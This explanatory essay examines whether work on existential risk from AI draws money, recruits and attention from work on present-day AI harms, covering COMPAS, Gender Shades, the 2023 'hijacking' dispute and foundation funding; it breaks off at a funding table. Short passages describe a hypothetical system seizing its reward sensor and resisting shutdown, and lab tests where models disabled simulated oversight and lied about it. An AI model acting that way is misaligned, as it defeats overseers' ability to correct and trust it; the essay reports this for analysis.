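# Money, recruits and attention: how resources are divided between existential risk from AI and the harms AI does today

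## Who are the two groups, and what do they both need?

Researchers who study what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI) mostly belong to one of two fields. AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI systems already cause, including discrimination, wrongful denial of services, surveillance, fraud, deepfakes and job loss. AI safety researchers mainly study catastrophic and existential risk from more advanced systems. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. The two fields developed largely separately during the 2010s, with different founders, conferences and donors, but both need grants, graduate students and attention from lawmakers. Since 2023, some people in AI ethics have complained that AI safety takes these resources away from them.

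### A sentencing score and a runaway system

In 2013 a judge in Barron County, Wisconsin, sentenced Paul Zilly for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The lawyers had agreed on a year in county jail. But the judge had seen a computer-generated score that put Zilly at high risk of committing a future violent crime, and he rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. He later cut the sentence to eighteen months, and told the court he would probably have given that sentence originally if he hadn't seen the score.

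The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported the case in *Machine Bias* (2016) and then tested the software, Northpointe's COMPAS, which bases its score on 137 questions, none of them about race. Its reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of the white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 per cent of the white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0 per cent of the Black defendants.

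Northpointe rejected the analysis, and according to the dataset catalogue Criminal Justice Datasheets, later researchers also challenged its conclusion. They disagree partly because equal treatment has more than one meaning. COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but the errors ran in opposite directions. If one group has a higher rearrest rate, a score whose "high risk" label is right equally often in both groups will generally flag more of that group's members who would not be rearrested. Whichever measure a court prefers, the errors concern identifiable people, and anyone with the records can count them.

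The other kind of damage has never happened, so there are no cases to count. Holden Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), described one way it could begin. Engineers often train a system by giving it a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game, and letting it learn whatever behaviour raises the number. A much more capable system working outside a game might instead set its own reward sensor to the maximum, then keep anyone from switching it off or setting the sensor back. Formally, that is a correct solution to the problem its designers posed. It might never appear in testing, since only a sophisticated system with wide access to the real world could carry it out.

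Specialists call the outcome loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines it as a situation where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Researchers have seen crude versions of some of this in laboratory tests, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so.

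Experts disagree widely about how much such results matter. Bengio and colleagues cite some who find human extinction plausible and others who think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem. More recent assessments have not settled the question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) treats highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as an imminent concern, based on "some early signs". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible and recommends that governments keep watching for the abilities that would enable them.

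### Where AI ethics came from

Computer scientists were holding small workshops on fairness in machine learning several years before the COMPAS story. The story gave them a public example and public data, and according to the course notes *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*, that combination significantly sped up research on the subject.

In February 2018 the workshops grew into a full conference at New York University's law school. In a press release, the organisers said they expected over 450 attendees and 17 peer-reviewed papers on the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithms. The MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook's research arm helped pay for it. The conference, now called ACM FAccT, had published 942 papers by July 2025.

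One of those first papers, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), produced the field's best-known result. It tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The paper also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2 per cent of another, so a product could score well on either while failing badly on darker faces.

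Timnit Gebru went on to co-lead Google's ethical AI team. On 2 December 2020 she announced that the company had forced her out. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said she had told the company she would resign unless it met certain conditions, which it would not do. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter. The conflict concerned a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others about large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. In MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), a journalist who obtained a draft listed its main worries: energy use and cost, training data too large for anyone to check, fluent text that could fool people, and "misdirected research effort". The last was already an argument about resources, but it was about the talent the technology industry was putting into ever larger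 models, not about AI safety.

### Where AI safety came from

Worry about machines slipping out of human control goes back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. The modern field formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* sets out the core argument. A machine much more intelligent than people might use its intelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage over them. If its behaviour were then incompatible with human well-being, it could threaten humanity's existence. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or wish anyone ill.

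In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk responded by promising $10 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. One team would study how to align superintelligent systems with human values. Others would study more familiar subjects, including AI that explains its decisions to people, the economic effects of AI, and human control over weapons.

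Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, soon became the field's largest funder. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna provide most of its money. Karnofsky, who then led it, announced in 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He gave at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI as consequential as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within twenty years. He acknowledged doubts, including that he and his advisers might be in an echo chamber.

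His reasoning drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find where money and careers do the most good. Its followers usually calculate expected value, multiplying the size of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a later post from Open Philanthropy, gives a toy example. A $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, even though it will probably achieve nothing. If the grant also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of damage, its value drops to 20. By this arithmetic, a modest chance of preventing an enormous catastrophe can be worth more than the near-certain repair of a smaller harm.

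Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that the interests of future people, who may vastly outnumber those alive now, should weigh heavily in today's choices. On this view, extinction would be far worse than the deaths it caused, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

Open Philanthropy chose causes for their importance, tractability (whether useful work is possible) and neglectedness (how few others fund them). Karnofsky knew of no private funder besides Musk giving on a comparable scale to reduce risks from advanced AI. He also considered mass job loss from automation but was less inclined to work on it, because he thought it would probably come gradually, had a milder worst case and was somewhat less neglected.

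Because there were few established organisations to support, much of the plan was field-building, which means giving grants for courses, student groups, fellowships and new organisations in order to enlarge a field. Together these form what funders call a talent pipeline, the steps that take a student from first contact with a subject to a job in it.

### The trouble with "present" and "future"

The two fields divide only roughly into one that works on the present and one that works on the future. Job loss appears on most lists of present-day harms, yet much of the worry about it concerns things AI has not yet done. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of the day. Ten years later, the *Singapore Consensus* calls for continuous monitoring of Anthropic's Claude Mythos because of its skill at cyberattacks. The fields may differ more clearly in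 their evidence. Researchers can document a biased score after the fact, whereas the case for existential risk still rests on argument, forecasts and how AI behaves in the laboratory.

Definitions of "AI safety" vary too. Some people use the term for any effort to prevent harm from AI, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field is better off without a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks. In practice, funders don't separate the two strictly either. Open Philanthropy, for example, expected much of its AI policy spending to go to "more immediate, tractable issues", provided the work had a decent chance of improving long-run outcomes.

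Many researchers also work across both fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by counting keywords typical of each field. Among researchers with at least two papers, 27 per cent used only safety terms, 22 per cent used only ethics terms, and 51 per cent used some of both. The last figure overstates the overlap a little, since a single stray keyword is enough to put a researcher in the mixed group. Even so, it suggests that the two fields are not completely separate.

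### Money, people and attention

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a struggle between the fields over "scarce resources", including funding, preparedness, public awareness and attention. For practical purposes, the fields compete for money, trained people, and the attention of the public and lawmakers.

Money is scarce even though the AI industry is rich, because companies control most of it. Gebru's exit showed researchers what can happen when their findings touch an employer's main product. Bender said at the time that relying on company jobs had been good for AI ethics in many ways but had created incentives that might not be best for science. Work that is independent of the companies needs money from foundations and governments. The 2015 grant round turned away about seven applicants for every one it funded. Public bodies have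 limited budgets too. The European Union's AI Office and the national safety institutes must each cover many risks, and they choose different priorities. South Korea's institute includes loss of control in its remit, while the American one focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Both fields need people who take years to train. In 2016 Karnofsky saw little overlap between people who worked on AI risk and people with real experience of mainstream AI research, and he described his senior staff's time as scarcer than money. AI ethics needs an equally unusual mix of computer science with law or social science. A doctoral student normally writes one thesis, so choosing a topic commits the student for several years. Both fields also appeal to the same sort of idealistic student. Paul Edwards helped to design a Stanford course on human extinction in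 2018. He expected the class to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some of the students cared more about AI destroying mankind, according to a Washington Post article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted in July 2023.

The pool of possible recruits is much larger than either field, though. Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 conference papers, and only about 6 per cent passed their filters for safety or ethics. A student who joins AI safety might otherwise have worked in AI ethics, or in neither field, for example on making chatbots faster.

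Attention is limited because a legislature sits for only so many days and a report has only so many pages. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those four subjects to other bodies, such as a United Nations panel. But the supply of attention is less fixed than the supply of money. A reader who becomes interested in AI through an alarming story about one danger may go on to read about another.

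### Spring 2023

Until 2023 few people outside the two fields had reason to care how they got along. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Besides the loss of control of civilisation, the letter raised propaganda and the automation of jobs. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, signed it. On 29 March Yudkowsky went further and called in *Time* for AI development to shut down. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, another of the founders, left Google to warn about the technology.

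On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention the harms AI does today. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems.

Within weeks, prominent figures in AI ethics were objecting in the press that talk of extinction had "hijacked" attention from damage already under way, and the complaint soon extended to donors' money and student recruits. Surprisingly little of this dispute appears in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to grade how 3,536 papers from both fields, most from 2018 or later, dealt with the other side. About 95 per cent did not engage with it substantially, and 32 papers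 tried to discredit it.

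## What does the hijacking charge claim, and does the argument hold?

The word "hijack" entered the dispute on 2 June 2023, three days after the extinction statement, when the Atlantic published Matteo Wong's *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, also titled "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" (Wong, 2023). Wong interviewed Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. She told him that people were using a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to "hijack attention around what is the problem that regulation needs to solve". *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), an essay on fromjason.xyz, was still quoting her line from the article two and a half years later.

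Timnit Gebru used the word a month after Whittaker, telling the Washington Post that "the conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists complained that talk of rogue AI drew attention away from racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage, and from models that scrape artists' work without paying for it. Whittaker and Gebru were both talking about attention, although the Post's article was mainly about donors who pay to recruit students. Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, objected in her 2023 book *Unmasking AI* that putting hypothetical existential harms ahead of existing ones shifts resources as well as lawmakers' attention.

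In June 2023, the journal Nature sided with the critics in an editorial entitled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes the editorial as calling the extinction warnings "a magician's sleight of hand".

Several people in the technology industry said something similar that year, for reasons of their own. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, called it "absurd" to spend the public's time debating extinction, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time'*. He wanted to discuss fake social media accounts that could create a false impression of consensus before an election, and chatbots that make up medical advice. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said many of the warnings were about models that "don't currently exist",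 according to Fortune (2023). Before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, he said that people who spend so much time worrying about something "out there" "spend less time worrying about stuff right here", as quoted in DailyAI's *Nick Clegg* (2023).

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen worried instead that hyping such fears would slow the technology down. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the think tank CSIS, similarly warns that exaggerated fear leads to bad policy, and it dismisses many existing norms for responsible AI as unnecessary. AI ethicists, who helped write those norms, share an opponent with Andreessen and CSIS, but they want more regulation of today's products, while Andreessen and CSIS want less interference.

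### Four losses and a motive

The critics conflate at least four claims about what present-day harms lose: money, people, public attention and legal protection. These losses need not occur together. A billionaire can multiply grants for AI safety without changing what the public worries about. Voters can come to fear extinction while their legislature passes a law on deepfakes. A student can choose a thesis on runaway systems in a year when ethics departments have more grants than ever. The evidence for each claim also differs: grant records for money, career histories for people, surveys for attention, and statutes and enforcement for legal protection.

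Whittaker's complaint was mainly about law. In spring 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a new agency to oversee powerful models. Whittaker told Wong that this amounted to "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the companies would shape the agency and weaken it. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, said such an agency would take decades to build, and that the "sci-fi narrative" distracted from problems people could start working on immediately. Regulators could instead make companies document their training data, or enforce existing civil rights and consumer protection law against algorithms.

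Critics often add a claim about motive, that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it advertises their products and helps protect them from competitors. The linguist Emily Bender told Wong that the extinction story "makes the product seem more powerful". Altman suggested licences for companies trusted to train AI models, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the rival company Stability AI, remarked that licences "are a kinda moat", as quoted by The Conversation. Critics could also point out that, days after asking the Senate for regulation, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its rules were too strict. He then said it had no plans to leave.

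Self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, signed the extinction statement, and Altman had written about the danger before OpenAI existed. There are also commercial interests on both sides. The Independent reported that Clegg preferred to regulate the "use cases" of AI rather than the technology itself, which would probably shift some of the burden from Meta to its customers. In any case, motive doesn't determine whether AI ethics loses resources, since a sincere donor can draw a great deal away from it while a company that repeats a warning for selfish reasons may draw nothing.

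### Measuring displacement

Displacement is a loss to work on present-day harms that would not have happened without the growth of work on existential risk. It can be expressed as a rate: the fall in resources for present-day harms per extra dollar for existential risk. Let *X* be spending on existential risk and *P* spending on present-day harms. The subscript 1 marks what actually happened, and 0 marks what would have happened if concern about extinction had never grown. Then

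displacement rate = (*P*₀ − *P*₁) / (*X*₁ − *X*₀)

At a rate of 1, work on present-day harms loses a dollar for every extra dollar that goes to existential risk. At 0 it loses nothing, and below 0 it gains funding. Three invented cases, in millions of dollars a year, show the difference.

| Case | Existential risk, without the growth | Present-day harms, without the growth | Existential risk, actual | Present-day harms, actual | Displacement rate |
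|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 20 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 0.25 |
| New donor | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Wider alarm | 20 | 10 | 60 | 20 | −0.25 |

In the fixed-budget case, a foundation gives another $40 million to existential risk by taking $10 million from AI ethics and $30 million from its other programmes. The rate is 10/40, or 0.25. In the new-donor case, someone who would have spent $40 million on malaria nets gives it to AI safety instead. Ethics spending stays at $20 million, so the rate is zero, though the malaria charity goes without the $40 million. In the wider-alarm case, a government sets up an AI programme because it fears extinction. It puts $40 million into catastrophic risks and, since it is now funding AI research, $10 million into bias and fraud. The rate is −10/40, or −0.25.

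All three histories end with $60 million on one side and $20 million on the other, so no one could tell from the final figures alone which had occurred. Comparing one year with the next doesn't settle the matter either, because a field can grow and still lose funding to the other side. Ethics spending might rise from $15 million to $20 million, for example, when it would otherwise have reached $30 million.

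The difficulty is always estimating *P*₀, which nobody can observe. Researchers can use a donor's stated priorities, for instance, or, for attention, experiments that show extinction warnings to only some people. The answer may also vary by resource, since a doctoral thesis is harder to share between two fields than a reader's interest.

### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' reasoning step by step, which few scholars had done before. It presents this "Distraction Argument" as a plausible reconstruction rather than any one critic's view. Most of the seven authors are philosophers. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a party to the dispute because it organised the 2023 pause letter.

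Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at future AI. The second is that, if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows logically, so the argument holds if both premises are true. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present-day harms.

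They accept that investment soared. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains the rise better than fear does, since the product attracted investors and frightened people at the same time. They find no evidence that the fear attracted the money. They may be right about 2023, but they overlook an earlier link between fear and investment. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that early warnings inspired the creation of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and enormously powerful. Even so, a boom in AI investment doesn't show that AI ethics lost resources, and some of the new money could pay for work on current problems.

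Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the extinction statement as well as executives. They add that business leaders have long dominated policy debates because they are rich and powerful, and that in industries such as tobacco they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues concede that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but they blame the profit motive. Altman's appearance before the Senate fits their explanation and the critics' about equally well.

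Their case about how companies frame the debate is weaker. They point to Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called his company's biased and historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers' complaints that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which suggests the company was trying to suppress talk of all harms. But a company can silence its staff and still steer public debate, and OpenAI's chief executive had signed the extinction statement.

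The case against the hijacking charge is stronger on legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. These examples go no further than 2024, but they rule out the simple claim that concern about extinction crowded everything else off lawmakers' agenda. They can't show how many more laws on present-day harms would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

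Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum. A large-scale danger has many possible causes, so discussing it can bring other risks into view. They accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might start by cleaning the training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless. They conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported".

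That is fair to the public debate, in which critics mostly asserted the causal link. It doesn't show that the link is absent. Part of the evidence is that interest in present-day harms held steady or grew, but it might have grown more without the attention to existential risk. Under the reconstruction, critics must also defend all four effects, when one might be enough. None of those effects involves foundation grants or student recruits, and apart from a brief reference to continued funding for AI ethics organisations, the paper barely addresses the complaint about money and people.

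### How low should the bar be?

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who co-founded the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticized the Nature editorial on different grounds. He and Matthew Connelly replied within a month in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and Price developed the reply in *Big bang, low bar*. His rule, which the title sums up, is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

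Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed to limit catastrophic failures to one in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed afterwards put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside therefore has to be extraordinarily sure, and Price thinks Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be that sure.

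A standard objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the threatened disaster is big enough, anyone can block anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts the point in general, but replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and that the people claiming them include leading scientists in the field.

Price makes a good case that somebody should be studying extinction risk. His rule does not determine how many people should do so, or whose budget should pay for them. A hospital that must take chest pain seriously still has to decide how many cardiologists to hire. Price acknowledges that time and money are finite and recommends a "joined-up approach" to short-term and long-term risks. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral students who work on AI safety, similarly argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published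 in Time, that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, doubts that the two concerns can share a budget without conflict. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the organisation says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how longtermists rank them. When longtermists multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any harm confined to the present. Rights count for especially little in this calculation because dignity and justice are hard to quantify. Loi and colleagues write that the two approaches could in theory inform each other, but that "one framework is designed to override the other".

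They also accuse longtermists of preferring dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could erode democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate, which would expose humanity to some later catastrophe. They consider this path about as plausible as misaligned AI but say longtermists give it far less attention, though they admit that establishing such a bias would take empirical research. Their view of motive is close to Bender and Whittaker's. They think longtermism suits companies because it concentrates on risks that don't threaten current business models.

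This is a persuasive description of a pure longtermist, but actual donors are less consistent. Open Philanthropy, for example, expected to spend much of its AI policy money on more immediate issues. The override also doesn't show what the money would otherwise have funded. If a donor's second choice was malaria nets, AI ethics lost nothing when the donor chose AI safety.

### Is the risk still speculative?

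In 2023 many critics dismissed existential risk from AI as fiction. Wong wrote that the AI apocalypse "remains science fiction", and Whittaker told him that new models were "just more data and parameters", with no fundamental step changes. In another interview, which The Living Library excerpted, she said there was no more evidence of existential risk than there had been in 1950.

Her assessment of the technology has aged badly. Superintelligence still doesn't exist, so Clegg's remark remains literally true, but AI systems that plan and act with little supervision are now ordinary commercial products. Researchers have also watched models disable simulated oversight in a laboratory, which nobody could have done in 1950. Even the Atlantic changed its tone in August 2025, when it published Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* with a summary describing the industry's apocalyptic voices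 as "harder to dismiss".

But greater ability alone doesn't produce a loss of control, and the October 2026 assessment of the evidence still found such scenarios only weakly plausible. Some critics haven't changed their minds. In the February 2026 essay *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot reads the warnings as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" and as mattering little for policy.

Expert forecasts can't settle how likely an AI disaster is. Some forecast when AI will match human researchers, but someone can expect that very soon and still think disaster unlikely. Loi and colleagues point out that survey figures on advanced AI are personal judgements about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials. Price answers that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to go on either, and that decision-makers often have to use rough estimates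 because waiting is also a choice. Both points seem right. Calling the risk "mere speculation" is too dismissive for late 2026, but nobody has a measured probability for it.

The hijacking charge can hold even if existential risk from AI isn't speculative. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, criticising the 2023 pause letter in a post quoted by Techdirt, called its long-term concerns "valid" but said people had repeatedly deployed them "to divert attention from present harms". Concern about a danger, real or not, may or may not displace work on other problems, so how much it does is a separate question from how likely a catastrophe is.

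### Disagreement about the odds

Whether people think displacement is bad depends partly on how likely they think extinction is. Suppose displacement is one for one, and $10 million moves from a project that would have saved thousands of families from wrongly losing their benefits to research that cuts the risk of human extinction by one ten-thousandth of its current level. Someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent will calculate 0.1 × 0.0001 × 8 billion, or 80,000 lives saved on average, and approve. Someone who puts it at one in a million will get 0.8 of a life and call the same transfer a hijacking, because they see thousands of families abandoned for almost nothing.

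Much of the dispute takes this form, but better estimates of the odds would not settle it. The one ten-thousandth is a guess, and a critic may think the research would achieve nothing even if the danger were real. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published the day after the extinction statement, argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and points to the pandemic and the threat of nuclear war at the time. AlgorithmWatch would object, at almost any odds, to trading some people's rights for a statistical benefit to others. Wong raised a question of fairness, arguing that algorithmic harms fall mainly on marginalised communities and are easier to ignore, while a collapse of civilisation would hurt the privileged too.

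Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, responded to the critics in the same Washington Post article. He said that harms such as algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, and that they and the larger danger both came from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. But the theoretical risks, he said, "were not garnering sufficient attention from others", partly because people considered them speculative. By that reasoning, other people's doubts about the risks are part of the case for funding work on those risks, which is hard for anyone who shares the doubts to accept.

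## How much philanthropic money does each side get?

Private donors now give far more to AI safety than to work on present-day harms. Coefficient Giving, still the largest safety funder, expects to commit more than $1 billion to the field in 2026. The largest pledge for work on present-day harms is Humanity AI, a joint programme of ten American foundations that averages $100 million a year. The ratio is ten to one, but other defensible assumptions give ratios from about three to one to forty to one. Most of the gap is recent. In 2023, when AI ethicists began complaining about the wealth of safety donors, the two sides may have had similar amounts to spend.

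### What the safety donors give

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Commitments are promises to grantees that often cover several years, so much of the August money will arrive later.

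Coefficient is hurrying because its staff think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors, and want safety organisations to be large enough by then to use the money well. They have cut their own procedures, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient recently approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

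AI safety has also become a larger part of Coefficient's funding. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. AI safety therefore took about a third. An outside count, which may have used a narrower definition, put the share nearer 12 per cent in the organisation's earlier years.

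Figures for the other large donors are rougher. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich people on their giving and runs its own funds, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of its funds, put the 2025 total at over $50 million, including work on nuclear weapons. The usual estimate for 2026, about $350 million, is extrapolated by doubling the $177 million increase in a total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June.

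The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It had announced $130 million in grants by the middle of 2026, so the estimate of $250 million for the full year is also an extrapolation. Its programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models, but also AI's effects on young people, which many would call a present-day harm.

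Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026. Its interests include the misuse of AI, cooperation between advanced systems, and the welfare of AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million in 2025 and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, put $10 million into academic safety research in 2025 and may double that in 2026. It spends more of its AI budget on making AI useful or more capable than on safety.

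### What the other foundations give

Donors who care about present-day harms publish totals that are harder to use. On 1 November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, announced a joint initiative to support Vice President Kamala Harris's plans for AI. The headline figure was $200 million, but it is unclear how much of that was new money. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) described the foundations as "collectively contributing" more than that sum. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said they already "have $200 million invested in this field", and MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* said they were "already investing" it. Omidyar and Open Society gave no period, so nobody can turn the sum into a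 yearly figure. It also covered efforts to use AI for the public good, as well as work on harms.

In October 2025, six of those ten foundations and four others launched Humanity AI. According to the MacArthur Foundation, Humanity AI's ten members would spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reported that members have to make grants in at least one of the five areas, so a foundation could meet its obligation entirely through the arts. Some of the money goes into a pooled fund, and the members spend the rest through their own "aligned" grants.

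The pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026, and accounts of them differ. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the coalition gave $8 million to 12 organisations and set aside $10 million for an open competition. Ford lists ten grants of $500,000 and $3 million for AI Civics, a project to involve communities in decisions about AI, which add up to $8 million. There are 12 organisations if one counts the research institute Data & Society, which leads AI Civics, and its partner, the Digital Public Library of America. Mellon Foundation's release of the same name (2026) lists only nine grants of $500,000, omitting the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. Its grants add up to $7.5 million, one grant short of the stated total, so Ford's list is probably the complete one.

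The recipients include two organisations that people behind the hijacking charge helped to found, Whittaker's AI Now and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

Members of Humanity AI can also make their own grants of more than $500,000. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists eight aligned grants, including $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and $1 million for the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists who investigate AI. With their pooled grants of $500,000 each, AI Now gets $2.5 million in total and the Pulitzer Center gets $1.5 million.

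Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million competition on 10 September and closed it on 21 October. It had announced no winners by early December. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) sets grants at $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, so there could be as few as ten winners or more than a hundred. Applicants must work on education, labour or culture, and the communities AI affects must lead the projects. Audits of AI systems can qualify, but projects that are mainly research cannot. A university group that wanted to repeat *Gender Shades* would struggle to qualify. The competition leaves out democracy and security, although Humanity AI's security programme is the one that covers automated decisions about credit and lending.

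Europe has a smaller pool. In 2023 the European AI & Society Fund combined money from 14 foundations and supported 30 organisations. The number of funders has since risen to 18, according to the fund's announcement *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

In millions of dollars, the main totals are as follows.

| Side | Funder or pledge | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure counts |
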